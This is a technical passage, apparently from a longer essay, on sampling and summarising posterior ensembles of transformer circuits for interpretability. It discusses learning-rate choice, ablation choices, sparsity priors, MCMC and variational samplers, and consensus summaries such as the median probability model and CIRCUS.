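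Unlike MEG noise, which has a true level, β only expresses how much error the analyst will tolerate. Giving β a prior and estimating it from the same data does not work, because the factor exp(−βnD) is largest when β is zero. The estimate would be pulled towards zero, where the data have no effect. Bissiri and colleagues suggest an extra term that favours larger values of β, but the analyst must then choose how strong to make that term. Lee and colleagues conclude that setting the learning rate β requires held-out data.

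An analyst can easily generate new prompts for a neural network, so they could choose the learning rate β whose posterior best predicts the network's answers to held-out prompts. This may not narrow the choice much. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that predictions become insensitive to the learning rate as the original data set grows, and an analyst can make that data set almost as large as they like.

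Another approach is to choose the scale (the learning rate) so that credible sets have their stated coverage. The learning rate mainly controls the posterior's spread, and therefore the size of its credible sets (*Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, 2022). Syring and Martin's calibration algorithm resamples the data many times, computes a 95% credible set from each resample, and counts how often these sets contain the best estimate from the full data. It adjusts the learning rate until that share is close to 95%.

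*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compared this algorithm with three others in simulated regression problems. This algorithm tended to come closest to the stated coverage, though in some cases the model was too far from the truth for any learning rate to help. According to *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024), the method requires a lot of computation even in simple applications. For circuits, trying ten values of β on 100 resamples would mean sampling from 1,000 posteriors. The algorithm also needs a single best estimate as its target, which does not exist if several circuits tie.

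Without a reliable way to choose β, the safest course is to compute the posterior for several values and report which conclusions hold for all of them.

### The error depends on the ablation

The same circuit can have a low or a high D depending on how the analyst ablates the rest of the network. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* identified six choices that define an ablation experiment:

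- how finely to divide the network into components
- whether to intervene on nodes, edges or whole paths
- which value to substitute
- whether to intervene at every token or only at some
- whether to remove the signal from a clean run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

The paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

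The researchers varied these choices for the indirect object identification circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87% after ablating whole nodes at specific token positions, using average values. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. With specific token positions, the median was well above 100%, even though this version was the closest to Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit. Substituting signals from corrupted prompts lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position, and some combinations scored below zero.

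Even the order of the calculations affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores, and a few individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. An average can look good because very high and very low scores cancel out. To prevent this in a posterior, D should measure the size of the error on each prompt before averaging.

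Some of these differences reflect different questions, not measurement problems. The researchers showed this with a tiny transformer they had compiled from a known program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses the edge from the input only to learn each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this edge's signal with one from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero-ablation but not when the replacement comes from another prompt. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but all of them recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same type of ablation as the algorithms.

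Under zero-ablation, a posterior for this network would include the edge with near certainty. If the ablation used signals from another prompt instead of zeros, D would be the same with or without the edge, so the edge's posterior probability would equal its prior.

Evaluating a circuit more coarsely than it is described has a similar effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the chosen edges, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component where a chosen edge starts. Source-level evaluation raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It would also give the same D to any two circuits whose edges start at the same components, so the data could not determine where those edges should end.

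Some findings are less sensitive. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with average values in place of zeros and reached the same conclusions about how consistent and task-specific circuits are. These conclusions may have held because they are broader than a claim about a particular edge.

D can also combine several tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures both faithfulness and completeness. For completeness, it ablates the circuit and checks that the network does no better than if everything had been ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0 on this test. An analyst could add the two errors, but would have to decide how to weight them.

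### Priors that favour small circuits

The preference for small circuits has to come from the prior, because the full network always has zero error and a posterior based on error alone would never favour a smaller circuit. Circuit discovery methods already assume sparsity when they keep the smallest set of edges that reaches a target faithfulness. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe sparsity as one of the structures that can make an otherwise ill-posed problem solvable, but caution that a method can estimate well without giving valid measures of uncertainty.

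Giving every subgraph the same prior probability is equivalent to including each edge independently with probability 1/2. In GPT-2 small's graph of about 32,500 edges, the mean circuit size under this prior is about 16,250 edges, with a standard deviation of only 90, so circuits of the size researchers usually publish have almost no prior probability.

A simple alternative includes each edge independently with a small probability p. If the graph has N edges, a circuit with k of them has the prior probability

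P(C) = pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Each extra edge multiplies a circuit's prior probability by p/(1 − p). One of the two nearly separate circuits that Chen and colleagues found contained 3.56% of the graph's edges. If we set p to that fraction, 0.0356, each extra edge makes a circuit about 27 times less probable, which lowers its log probability by about 3.3 nats (natural-log units).

Adding an edge makes a circuit more probable only if it reduces the error enough to outweigh this prior penalty, and the reduction required is inversely proportional to βn. With β = 1, the edge must lower the average error by 0.0033 if there are 1,000 queries, but by only 0.00033 if there are 10,000. If β stays fixed, the posterior therefore moves towards larger circuits as the analyst adds queries, and eventually towards the full network, which can be prevented by holding βn constant.

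Typical circuits in the posterior can be large even though the prior penalizes each edge. The most probable single circuit under this prior is the empty one, but there are so many more circuits with about 1,157 edges that 95% of draws from the prior have between roughly 1,090 and 1,220. If only 50 edges affected the error, each circuit in the posterior ensemble would contain those 50 and about 1,155 irrelevant ones, which would vary from draw to draw. If the analyst expects circuits of about 50 edges, p should be about 0.15%, which raises the penalty to 6.5 nats per edge.

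Treating p as unknown and inferring it from the data would favour overly large circuits in this example. If 50 edges are needed to explain the data and the others make no difference, a uniform prior on p gives a posterior proportional to p⁵⁰. This peaks at p = 1, and a typical draw includes about 98% of the network, because adding an irrelevant edge never lowers the likelihood. Schmidt and colleagues' MEG method had some protection against this because it averaged over all possible currents. The weights inside a circuit are already fixed, so there is nothing similar to average over, and only the prior penalises size.

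### Connectivity and description length

A prior can also rule out circuits containing edges that do not lie on a path from the input to the output. Such an edge cannot carry information about the prompt to the answer. If the analyst ablates with signals from a corrupted prompt, the edge has no effect, so excluding it loses nothing. Under zero-ablation it can still have an effect, because an MLP that receives only zeros usually produces a constant output from its bias terms, and that constant may happen to improve the circuit's score. Whether to allow such edges depends on whether the analyst counts a constant signal as part of the explanation.

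Penalising each edge also penalises complete routes more than seems reasonable. Adding a route with three edges lowers the log prior by 9.9 nats, a factor of about 20,000 in probability, and may not reduce the error until all three edges are in place. The penalty also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Connecting a component to a head's query, key and value inputs incurs three penalties in the 32,491-edge graph, but only one in a coarser graph with a single edge between the two components. If two routes work equally well but one has an extra edge, the shorter is 27 times as probable under this prior, even when the extra edge only reflects how the researcher divided the network.

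Description length is another measure of simplicity. The prior probability of a circuit is then proportional to 2^−b, where b is the number of bits needed to describe it. Naming one of 32,491 edges takes about 15 bits (10.4 nats), so a plain list of edges is long. But a rule such as "every head in layer 9 connects to the output" describes twelve edges briefly. This prior therefore favours circuits with a regular structure, which are also easier for people to understand. Its weakness is that description length depends on the language used. A language with a short term for "name mover head" makes circuits with such heads more probable, which builds the conclusions of earlier research into the prior.

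*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* cites a proposal that ideal circuits achieve the best available trade-offs between faithfulness, completeness and description length. A posterior requires a fixed weighting of error against length, which β sets. The logarithm of a circuit's weight is minus its description length in nats, minus βnD, so a larger βn justifies a longer description for the same reduction in error.

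Some methods make similar choices without calling them a prior. In Parekh's proposed method, for example, adding several strict pruning settings lowers the scores of borderline edges, as a prior that favours smaller circuits would.

### Two paths that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with two routes, A and B, either of which can carry the input to the output alone. The network is small enough that we can work out the whole posterior by hand. Suppose the input is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the only query is the usual faithfulness test with zero-ablation. Circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are then always right, while the empty circuit is wrong half the time because it always outputs 0.

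Let the prior multiply a circuit's weight by 0.1 for each path it contains, and let β = 1. Ignoring sampling noise, the posterior is:

| Circuit | Error | Prior weight | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 1 | 0.743 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| {A} | 0 | 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.461 | 0.476 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.461 | 0.476 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.048 |

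After a single query, the prior still outweighs the evidence against the empty circuit. By 1,000 queries that circuit has negligible weight, and the weights of the other three are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, each divided by their sum of 0.21. More queries of the same kind will not change these proportions, because the three circuits have the same error.

The prior alone therefore determines how probability is divided among the three circuits. If the factor for each path is t, {A} and {B} each have probability 1/(2 + t), and {A, B} has probability t/(2 + t). A factor of 0.5 gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a factor of 1 gives a third each. Because both paths have the same factor, {A} and {B} are equally probable for any value of t.

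The network has both paths, but the circuit that contains both receives less than 5% of the posterior probability. Once one path is in the circuit, adding the second increases the penalty without lowering the error. This is sensible if the analyst wants the smallest part of the network that can do the task. To find everything in the network that can produce the answer, the analyst needs queries for which adding the second path lowers the error.

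## Sampling candidate circuits

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have sampled an ensemble of a language model's circuits from a posterior distribution, so the algorithm below is a proposal. It is built from methods that statisticians use to select variables and infer causal graphs.

### A random walk over edge masks

A mask assigns 1 to each edge the circuit keeps and 0 to each edge the analyst ablates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) masks edges instead of components because two circuits can keep the same components but connect them differently.

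The simplest MCMC algorithm for masks is the add-delete-swap sampler. Zhou, Yang, Vats and colleagues (2021), in *Dimension-free Mixing for High-dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, study it for problems in which a few of many measured variables affect an outcome. For circuits, each step would go as follows:

1. Choose at random whether to add, delete or swap, then choose the edge or pair of edges at random.
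2. Run the network on the prompts with the new mask and compute the average error D.
3. Calculate the acceptance ratio.
4. Accept or reject the change by the usual MCMC rule, using this ratio. After a rejection, record the current circuit again.

acceptance ratio = (new weight / current weight) × (chance of proposing the reverse change / chance of proposing this change)

The second fraction corrects for the walk proposing some changes more often than their reverse. Under the prior with p = 0.0356, each extra edge makes a circuit about 27 times less probable. A circuit with 1,157 edges leaves out 31,334. If the walk proposes additions and deletions equally often, it proposes adding a particular missing edge with probability ½ × 1/31,334, and then proposes deleting that edge with probability ½ × 1/1,158. The correction is the second probability divided by the first, or about 27. This cancels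 the drop in prior probability, so the walk nearly always accepts an edge that has no effect on the error. At 2,000 edges it accepts such an edge only 56% of the time, so the circuit tends to shrink.

Deletions work the same way in reverse. At βn = 230 and around 1,157 edges, the sampler accepts a deletion that raises D by 0.01 about one time in ten. A swap leaves the size unchanged, so its acceptance depends only on the change in error.

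Single-edge moves are poor at finding a route that lowers the error only when all its edges are present. A path move picks a route at random and flips every edge on it, adding the missing ones and deleting the others. Flipping the same route again restores the original circuit, so the acceptance probability needs no correction. A move that adds all three edges of a route is always accepted if it lowers D by at least 0.043.

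Most random proposals would involve edges that do nothing. Informed samplers propose promising changes more often, and Zhou and colleagues proved for variable selection that this can speed up mixing (how quickly a walk becomes independent of its starting point) enough to outweigh the computation needed to evaluate the alternatives. For circuits, attribution patching could give a rough score for every edge, but the analyst would have to recompute the scores at each proposed circuit to calculate the probability of proposing the reverse change.

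The proofs about mixing concern linear regression, where the posterior often concentrates on one true set of variables as data accumulate, according to *Adaptive random neighbourhood informed Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2021). They do not apply to circuits, where very different sets of edges may fit a language model equally well.

### The cost for GPT-2 small

Each step of the walk takes one masked run over all the prompts, because the current circuit's error is already known. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, found that ACDC needed between 3,401 and 19,940 such runs on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small.

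MCMC would need far more masked runs. If four chains each propose an average of 100 changes per edge, the full graph requires 13 million runs. At an assumed 0.1 seconds per run, that would take one processor 15 days. Khadka first cut the graph to the 3,000 edges with the highest attribution scores, which would reduce the total to 1.2 million runs, or 33 hours. These figures are rough because nobody knows whether 100 proposals per edge would be enough.

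Cutting the graph also gives every discarded edge a prior probability of zero. For the twelve training behaviours in Khadka's work, the faithfulness of the 3,000 edges together ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. But for induction, in which the network continues a repeated sequence, a faithful circuit required a candidate set of about 16,000 edges.

Using a fresh sample of 100 prompts at each step would also reduce computation, but it adds noise to the acceptance ratio. If the difference between two circuits' errors has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.005. Multiplied by 230, this sampling error typically changes the ratio by a factor of about three, so the walk no longer samples from the intended posterior.

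### How a chain gets stuck

The two nearly separate circuits that Chen and colleagues found have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Getting from the smaller to the larger takes 1,062 deletions and 1,193 additions, or 2,255 single-edge moves. If the additions came first, the circuit would grow to 2,351 edges, a size that has almost no prior probability.

Swapping the edges gradually avoids this growth but passes through mixtures of the two circuits, which may not be able to do the task. Suppose a mixture gives the two names equal probability while the full network puts nearly all its probability on one. The mixture's KL divergence is then about 0.69, and at βn = 230 its weight is about 10⁻⁶⁹ times that of a perfect circuit. A single chain would never cross such a barrier in practice, but nobody has measured the error of these mixtures, so the barrier may not exist.

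Similar barriers do occur elsewhere. Maleki and colleagues describe problems, including sparse regression, in which regions of high error separate the good solutions into clusters and cause some Markov chains to fail. The barriers depend on the error measure, and in one of these problems changing the measure made good solutions easy to find. For causal graphs, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that single-edge moves can have difficulty crossing between modes (separate regions of high probability) that differ in many edges. Gradients do not solve this, because they contain only local information.

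### Tempering, many starts and weighted particles

Parallel tempering runs several chains with different values of βn. At βn = 1, a guessing circuit has half the weight of a perfect one, so the walk can move freely. From time to time, two chains propose to exchange their circuits and do so with probability

exp[(b₁ − b₂)(D₁ − D₂)], or 1 if this is larger

where b is a chain's value of βn and D is the error of its current circuit. If the chain at 230 has an error of 0.02 and the chain at 115 has an error of 0.03, the exchange succeeds 32% of the time. Circuits found at low βn can thus reach the chain at 230, which is the only one whose draws come from the intended posterior. Doubling βn from about 1 to 230 takes nine chains and so costs nine times as much. *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (2025) combines tempering with gradient-based proposals for discrete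 distributions that have several modes.

A simpler precaution is to start chains from very different circuits. The analyst could find these circuits with several discovery methods, a search that penalises overlap, or simulated annealing, which gradually raises βn until the walk settles on a good circuit. *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers* (2025) describes simulated annealing as closely related to MCMC. Many starts can reveal other modes but not how probable they are. If seven chains stay near one circuit and three near another, the split reflects where the analyst started them.

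Weighted particles can estimate the relative probability of modes. A circuit version of SESAME would draw a population of masks from the prior and raise βn in small steps, reweighting and resampling the masks and making a few MCMC moves at each step. Raising βn from 100 to 110 multiplies the weight of a circuit with an error of 0.02 by 0.82 and that of a guessing circuit by 0.001. With 1,000 particles, 100 steps and ten moves per step, this takes a million masked runs. Luria and colleagues note that the computation SESAME requires is proportional to the number of particles.

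The starting population is a weakness. Khadka found that random subgraphs the size of a discovered circuit had a faithfulness of about zero, so hardly any masks drawn from the prior would select a circuit that does the task. Descendants of the first few masks to improve could take over the population and eliminate other modes.

### Checking convergence

Researchers would have to show that the sampler had run for long enough. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) reports diagnostics for a sampler of causal graphs that revealed its limited mixing, and an additional type of move did not fix the problem. A report on circuits would need at least these checks:

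- With β set to 0, the sampler should return the prior. Under the prior used here, each edge should appear in 3.56% of draws, and 95% of circuits should have about 1,090 to 1,220 edges. This test requires no runs of the network.
- On a network small enough for the analyst to enumerate every circuit, the sampled probabilities should match the exact ones.
- Chains from different starts should agree on the inclusion probability of each edge. Agreement on error and size is too weak, since Chen and colleagues' two circuits have the same accuracy and similar sizes. An edge that never changes in any chain may be certain, or the chains may be stuck.
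- The report should give the effective number of independent draws. Successive circuits differ by only a few edges, so 300,000 steps may be worth only a few hundred independent draws. With 100 of these, an inclusion probability of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.
- For tempering, the report should state how often circuits travelled between the lowest and highest βn. For particles, it should state how many of the original masks have surviving descendants.

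Passing these checks would not guarantee convergence, because all the chains could have missed the same mode.

### Learned masks as an approximate posterior

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions over masks and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. In the simplest family, each edge is present independently with its own probability. Using the KL divergence from this distribution to the posterior as the measure of closeness, the analyst minimises

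βn × expected error + 3.3 × expected number of edges − entropy

where 3.3 is the prior penalty per edge and entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads over different masks.

Methods that learn masks by gradient descent minimise a similar objective. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) treats each mask entry as a random variable with one learned parameter. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies random masks to individual weights and minimises the expected task loss plus a penalty on the expected number of weights kept. It then converts the mask to zeros and ones.

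That objective has no entropy term, so the distribution that optimizes it puts all its probability on a single best mask. A learned value of 0.9 for an edge is therefore not a posterior probability of 90%.

Adding the entropy term would still leave a problem, because independent edges cannot represent alternatives. In the example of two paths that each suffice, {A} and {B} each had 47.6% of the posterior after 1,000 queries, and {A, B} had the rest. The best independent approximation has two equally good solutions:

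| | Exact posterior | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A included | 52% | 100% | 9% |
| Path B included | 52% | 9% | 100% |

If each path were included independently with a probability of 52%, the empty circuit would have a probability of 23%, but its posterior probability is almost zero. The KL divergence penalises this mismatch so heavily that the optimiser converges on one path, and which one may depend on the random starting point. Repeating the optimisation would find both paths, but the number of runs that ended at each would not give their posterior probabilities.

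More flexible families of distributions can represent alternatives, but an unrestricted family has too many parameters. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026), on pruning networks, calculates that an unrestricted family needs one fewer parameter than there are possible masks, or about 17 trillion for keeping 10 of 100 weights. For causal graphs, *SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) models the dependence between edges with a flexible learned distribution and adds a technique that encourages it to cover several modes.

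*IBCircuit* (2026) applies a variational method to circuits. It adds Gaussian noise to the signals on edges, learns a noise weight for each edge, and keeps the edges with the least noise. It outputs a single circuit, and the noise does not represent uncertainty about which circuit is right.

### Samplers for causal graphs

Causal discovery infers from data which variables influence others. Its basic sampler, structure MCMC, adds, deletes or reverses one edge at a time and rejects graphs with cycles. Sampling circuits is simpler because the network fixes the direction of every edge and its subgraphs cannot contain cycles. However, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) reports that single-edge moves alone mix very slowly.

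Order MCMC mixes better by sampling orderings of the variables and summing over all the sets of parents that each ordering allows. It would not help with circuits because their components already have a known order. The sum is also practical only if the score splits into a separate term for each variable, but a circuit's error depends on all its edges together.

Other methods learn to approximate the posterior. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes one of these, DiBS, which gives each node vectors whose inner products determine the edge probabilities. DiBS can therefore use gradients to adjust a set of candidate graphs. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) points out that MCMC converges to the posterior, while the accuracy of learned methods is limited by the function they learn.

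A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds a graph one edge at a time and chooses after each edge whether to stop. Training adjusts these choices until the probability of finishing with a given graph is proportional to its weight. In the two-path example, a trained GFlowNet would start with A or B with equal probability, then stop 95.2% of the time and add the remaining path the rest of the time. This gives the exact posterior, which is impossible when each edge is sampled independently.

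No published work appears to apply GFlowNets to circuits. The most similar method is Khadka's, in which a neural network removes edges from the 3,000 candidate edges until it stops. Training on twelve behaviours took about 600,000 masked runs. After brief further training on each of seven new behaviours, the network found circuits of 290 to 700 edges with a faithfulness of 0.89 to 0.995. But training maximises a reward for small circuits that reach a target faithfulness, so the network does not sample circuits in proportion to their posterior weight.

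### Other uses of sampling in circuit research

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) use "sampling" in a different sense. To explain a model's answer to one question, they find a circuit for the question and for each of nine paraphrases, then keep the one most faithful on the original question. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct recovered about 60% of the model's performance. The usual method needed 51.7% of the edges to do as well.

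Using more paraphrases improves the best circuit but does not bring the collection closer to a posterior. Reweighting the circuits would not fix this, because the correct weights depend on the unknown probability that the procedure produces each circuit.

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples from a posterior over the weights of a small language model. The samples are therefore networks with slightly different weights, not different circuits in one fixed network. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes the CircuitKIT library, and none of the library's thirteen algorithms samples from a posterior.

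### What each kind of collection represents

The share of circuits that contain a given edge depends on how researchers assembled the collection. For causal graphs, *Scalable Bayesian structure learning* distinguishes Bayesian averaging, which weights each graph by its posterior probability, from bootstrap averaging, which weights it by how often it appears across resamples. Researchers can interpret the share as a posterior probability only if they drew the circuits from the posterior, and then only under the stated prior, error measure, ablation and β.

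| Collection | How a circuit enters it | What "80% of the circuits contain this edge" means |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior draws | In proportion to its posterior weight, if the sampler has converged | The edge has a posterior probability of about 80% under the stated model |
| Bootstrap circuits | A discovery method returns it for a resample of the prompts | The method selects the edge in 80% of resamples |
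| Circuits from varied settings | A discovery method returns it under settings the analyst chose | The edge survives under 80% of those settings, a share that changes if the analyst adds more settings of one kind |
| Circuits from a diversity-seeking search | It does the task and differs from circuits already found | The search often reused the edge despite the penalty, and a different penalty could change the share |

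## Summarising an ensemble of circuits

An ensemble of several thousand circuits is too large to read, so the analyst has to reduce it to a few summaries. The simplest is each edge's inclusion probability, which the analyst estimates as the share of draws that contain the edge. Schmidt and colleagues did the equivalent for their MEG recordings by mapping the share of samples in which each small cube of tissue was active.

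In the two-path example, the posterior after 1,000 queries gave {A} and {B} 47.6% each and {A, B} the remaining 4.8%. Each path therefore has an inclusion probability of 0.524. Every circuit with appreciable weight contains at least one of the paths, so the statement "A or B" has a probability of 1. Someone who saw only the two inclusion probabilities would miss this and might think the evidence for both paths was weak.

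### Statements about several edges

Inclusion probabilities cannot show this because each one describes a single edge. They would be the same if paths A and B were independent, but then almost a quarter of the circuits would contain neither path.

The draws also show how often two edges appear together, and edges that do so much less often than they would if they were independent may be alternatives. A and B appear together in 4.8% of circuits, compared with 27% if they were independent. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so it makes sense to look only at edges with intermediate inclusion probabilities. Some pairs will still stand out by chance, which the analyst can guard against by searching half of the draws and estimating the probabilities from the other half.

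Geneticists have a formal version of "A or B". Neighbouring DNA variants are often inherited together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects a trait. SuSiE, which Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, reports sets of variants instead of picking one. *Integration of Expression QTLs with fine mapping via SuSiE* defines a credible set at level ρ as a set of variables that has at least probability ρ of containing one with a real effect. By this definition, {A, B} is a 95% credible set, but A alone is not. The aim is to report as many such sets as the data support, each as small as possible.

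### Credible sets of circuits, and clusters

A credible set can also consist of whole circuits. In the two-path example, the smallest set with at least 95% of the posterior probability contains the circuits {A} and {B}, which together have 95.2%. It leaves out {A, B}, although the network has both paths.

For a language model, the 95% set would be too long to be useful. If each draw includes dozens of irrelevant edges, hardly any two draws will be identical, so the set will be nearly as long as the ensemble. Grouping similar circuits into clusters gives a shorter summary. Each cluster's weight is the share of draws it contains, and the analyst can report inclusion probabilities separately for each cluster. The weights are only meaningful if the sampler moved freely between clusters.

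Irrelevant edges can also make circuits with the same essential edges look dissimilar. If two circuits shared 50 essential edges and each had about 1,155 irrelevant ones drawn at random from GPT-2 small's graph, they would have about 91 edges in common and a Jaccard index of only 0.04. Ignoring edges whose posterior inclusion probability is close to its prior value would largely solve this.

Each cluster also needs an example circuit. A good choice is the draw that is most similar on average to the others in its cluster, because the sampler has already measured its error.

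### Why a consensus circuit may not work

A consensus circuit, made of the edges that appear in all or most sampled circuits, may not work even if every sampled circuit does. Suppose every circuit in a working ensemble ends with the same edge from one head to the output, but the signal reaches that head through one of three earlier heads, each in a third of the circuits. A majority consensus keeps the final edge but drops the edges from all three earlier heads, so it receives no information about the prompt.

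Neuroscientists found the same problem in models of single neurons. In crabs, the conductances of a given type of neuron, which determine how easily different ions flow through its membrane, can vary three- or fourfold between animals. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) simulated 2,000 neurons with random values for five conductances. Of these, 164 fired one spike per burst, but a neuron built with the average conductances of those 164 fired three.

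A second spike requires enough sodium conductance to start it and enough potassium conductance to reset the cell after the first. A neuron therefore fires only once if either or both conductances are low. On a graph of the two conductances, these one-spike neurons form an L shape. Neurons in one arm raise the average sodium conductance and neurons in the other raise the average potassium conductance, so the average falls outside the L and does not describe a one-spike neuron.

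Choosing values near the average did not help much. Of 500 further neurons with conductances within about one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired one spike per burst. Neither conductance's distribution, taken alone, showed two separate groups. Golowasch and colleagues concluded that researchers need to measure several components together in the same animal.

The inclusion probabilities of an ensemble are also an average, over masks of zeros and ones. Keeping the edges above 50% gives the mask closest to that average, but this mask may not be a working circuit. Averaging did succeed for the simulated neurons with two or more spikes per burst, and the 11 edges common to all twenty of Chen and colleagues' circuits were over 90% accurate on their own. The analyst can check whether the consensus mask works by running it as a circuit and measuring its error.

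### The median probability model

Statisticians have studied the 50% rule in regression, where the task is to choose variables for prediction. In *Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, Barbieri and Berger (2004) call the set of variables with inclusion probabilities of at least 50% the median probability model. They proved that under certain conditions it predicts better than any other single model, including the most probable one. The main cases are uncorrelated variables and nested models, where each model contains all the variables of the one before it.

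One of their examples has 13 observations and four candidate variables, with inclusion probabilities of 95%, 73%, 43% and 55%. The most probable model has a probability of 28% and uses only the first two variables. The median model also includes the fourth. The ideal prediction is an average over all the models. The median model's expected squared distance from that average is 0.18, compared with 8.19 for the most probable model. The example does not meet the conditions of the proof, which suggests that the rule can work more widely.

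The median model is also easy to compute, since estimating whether each edge's probability is above or below 50% takes far fewer draws than finding the most probable of enormously many circuits. It satisfies some structural rules. For example, if every circuit with edge 1 must contain edge 2, then edge 2 is at least as probable as edge 1, so the median model cannot include edge 1 without edge 2. But a circuit usually needs at least one edge to bring information to a component, and it may not matter which. The median model can break this kind of rule by leaving out all of those edges, as it did with the three earlier heads.

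Barbieri and Berger describe a similar failure. If at least three variables are almost perfectly correlated and each candidate model may use only one, the variables share the probability equally. None has an inclusion probability of 50%, so the median model contains none of them and predicts badly. The two-path example would fail in the same way with a third path. With the same prior factor of 0.1 per path, each path would have an inclusion probability of 37%. The median circuit would therefore be empty, and it would be wrong half the time.

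In *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018) group models that differ only in which copies of a variable they use. They show for one common prior that the best single model includes a copy if the probability that at least one copy is included exceeds 50%. They also find that correlation usually harms the median model only slightly, and harms the most probable model more. This may not be true of circuits, which can fail completely when a single edge is missing.

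### Vote-splitting in stability selection

The same difficulty affects methods that count how often a search selects each feature. Stability selection repeatedly draws half of the data, runs a selection method on that half, and keeps the features that the method chooses in a large enough share of runs. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved in a simple setting that when two features are nearly interchangeable, the lasso, a standard regression method, tends to pick one of them at random. With q such features, each appears in about 1/q of the runs.

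In Faletto and Bien's simulation, ten features were close copies of one important hidden variable, and ten others had weaker effects. Any copy would have been more useful for prediction than any weaker feature, but many of the weaker features were selected more often. Faletto and Bien fix this by counting the runs that select at least one member of a group. The analyst has to know the groups or estimate them from correlations in the data. Correlated activity would not be enough to show that two edges in a network are interchangeable, so the analyst would have to ablate them separately and together.

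### CIRCUS

Parekh's CIRCUS adapts stability selection to circuits by varying the pruning settings instead of the data. It starts from an attribution graph for one prompt and one predicted token. Most nodes are features, patterns of activity that an auxiliary model has learned to detect in the network. Each edge is weighted by the direct effect of one node on another.

Two thresholds determine how much of the graph survives, one for nodes and one for edges. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under several pairs of thresholds and calculates the share of the resulting circuits that contain each edge:

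- **Core** edges appear in every circuit and form the consensus.
- **Contingent** edges appear in at least half of the circuits but not all. Parekh treats them as alternative pathways to report with the core.
- **Noise** edges appear in fewer than half, and CIRCUS marks them for rejection.

The settings must not be nested. If each setting loosens both thresholds of the previous one, every circuit contains the one before it, and the consensus is just the smallest circuit. CIRCUS avoids this by moving the two thresholds in opposite directions, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many edges while another does the opposite.

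Parekh tested the method on short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. With nine crossed settings, the consensus matched one of the individual circuits on only 8 of the Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts. It retained about 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Once the attribution graph was available, the whole procedure took 0.19 seconds.

The headline results are that the consensus was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits and that it affected the output when patched. For the second test, Parekh copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer:

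| Nodes patched | Shift towards the other answer | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes in the union (the ceiling) | 34.2 | 100% |
| Consensus | 19.4 | 57% |
| Random nodes, same number | 6.8 | 20% |
| Nodes matched for influence, same number | 1.6 | 5% |

However, the size comparison comes from a run with three nested settings, in which 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, appeared in every circuit. The patching results appear to come from the same run, since its summary gives the same difference between consensus and matched nodes. If so, the consensus was just the most strictly pruned circuit. The patching test then shows that strict pruning kept important nodes, but it provides little evidence that combining settings helps.

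Evidence from crossed settings is mixed. With nine settings, the consensus retained more edge weight than random sets of the same size drawn from the union on 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts, but on only 20 with five settings. The best individual circuit for each prompt beat the consensus on 44 of the 50, although an analyst would not know in advance which circuit that was.

An edge's frequency is also a poor guide to its causal importance. In the three-setting run, the rank correlation between an edge's frequency and the approximate effect of ablating it was 0.29. Frequency is more closely related to attribution, because an edge with a large attribution score will survive almost any threshold, even if the score is wrong. Edges that survived all 25 settings of a larger grid had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one.

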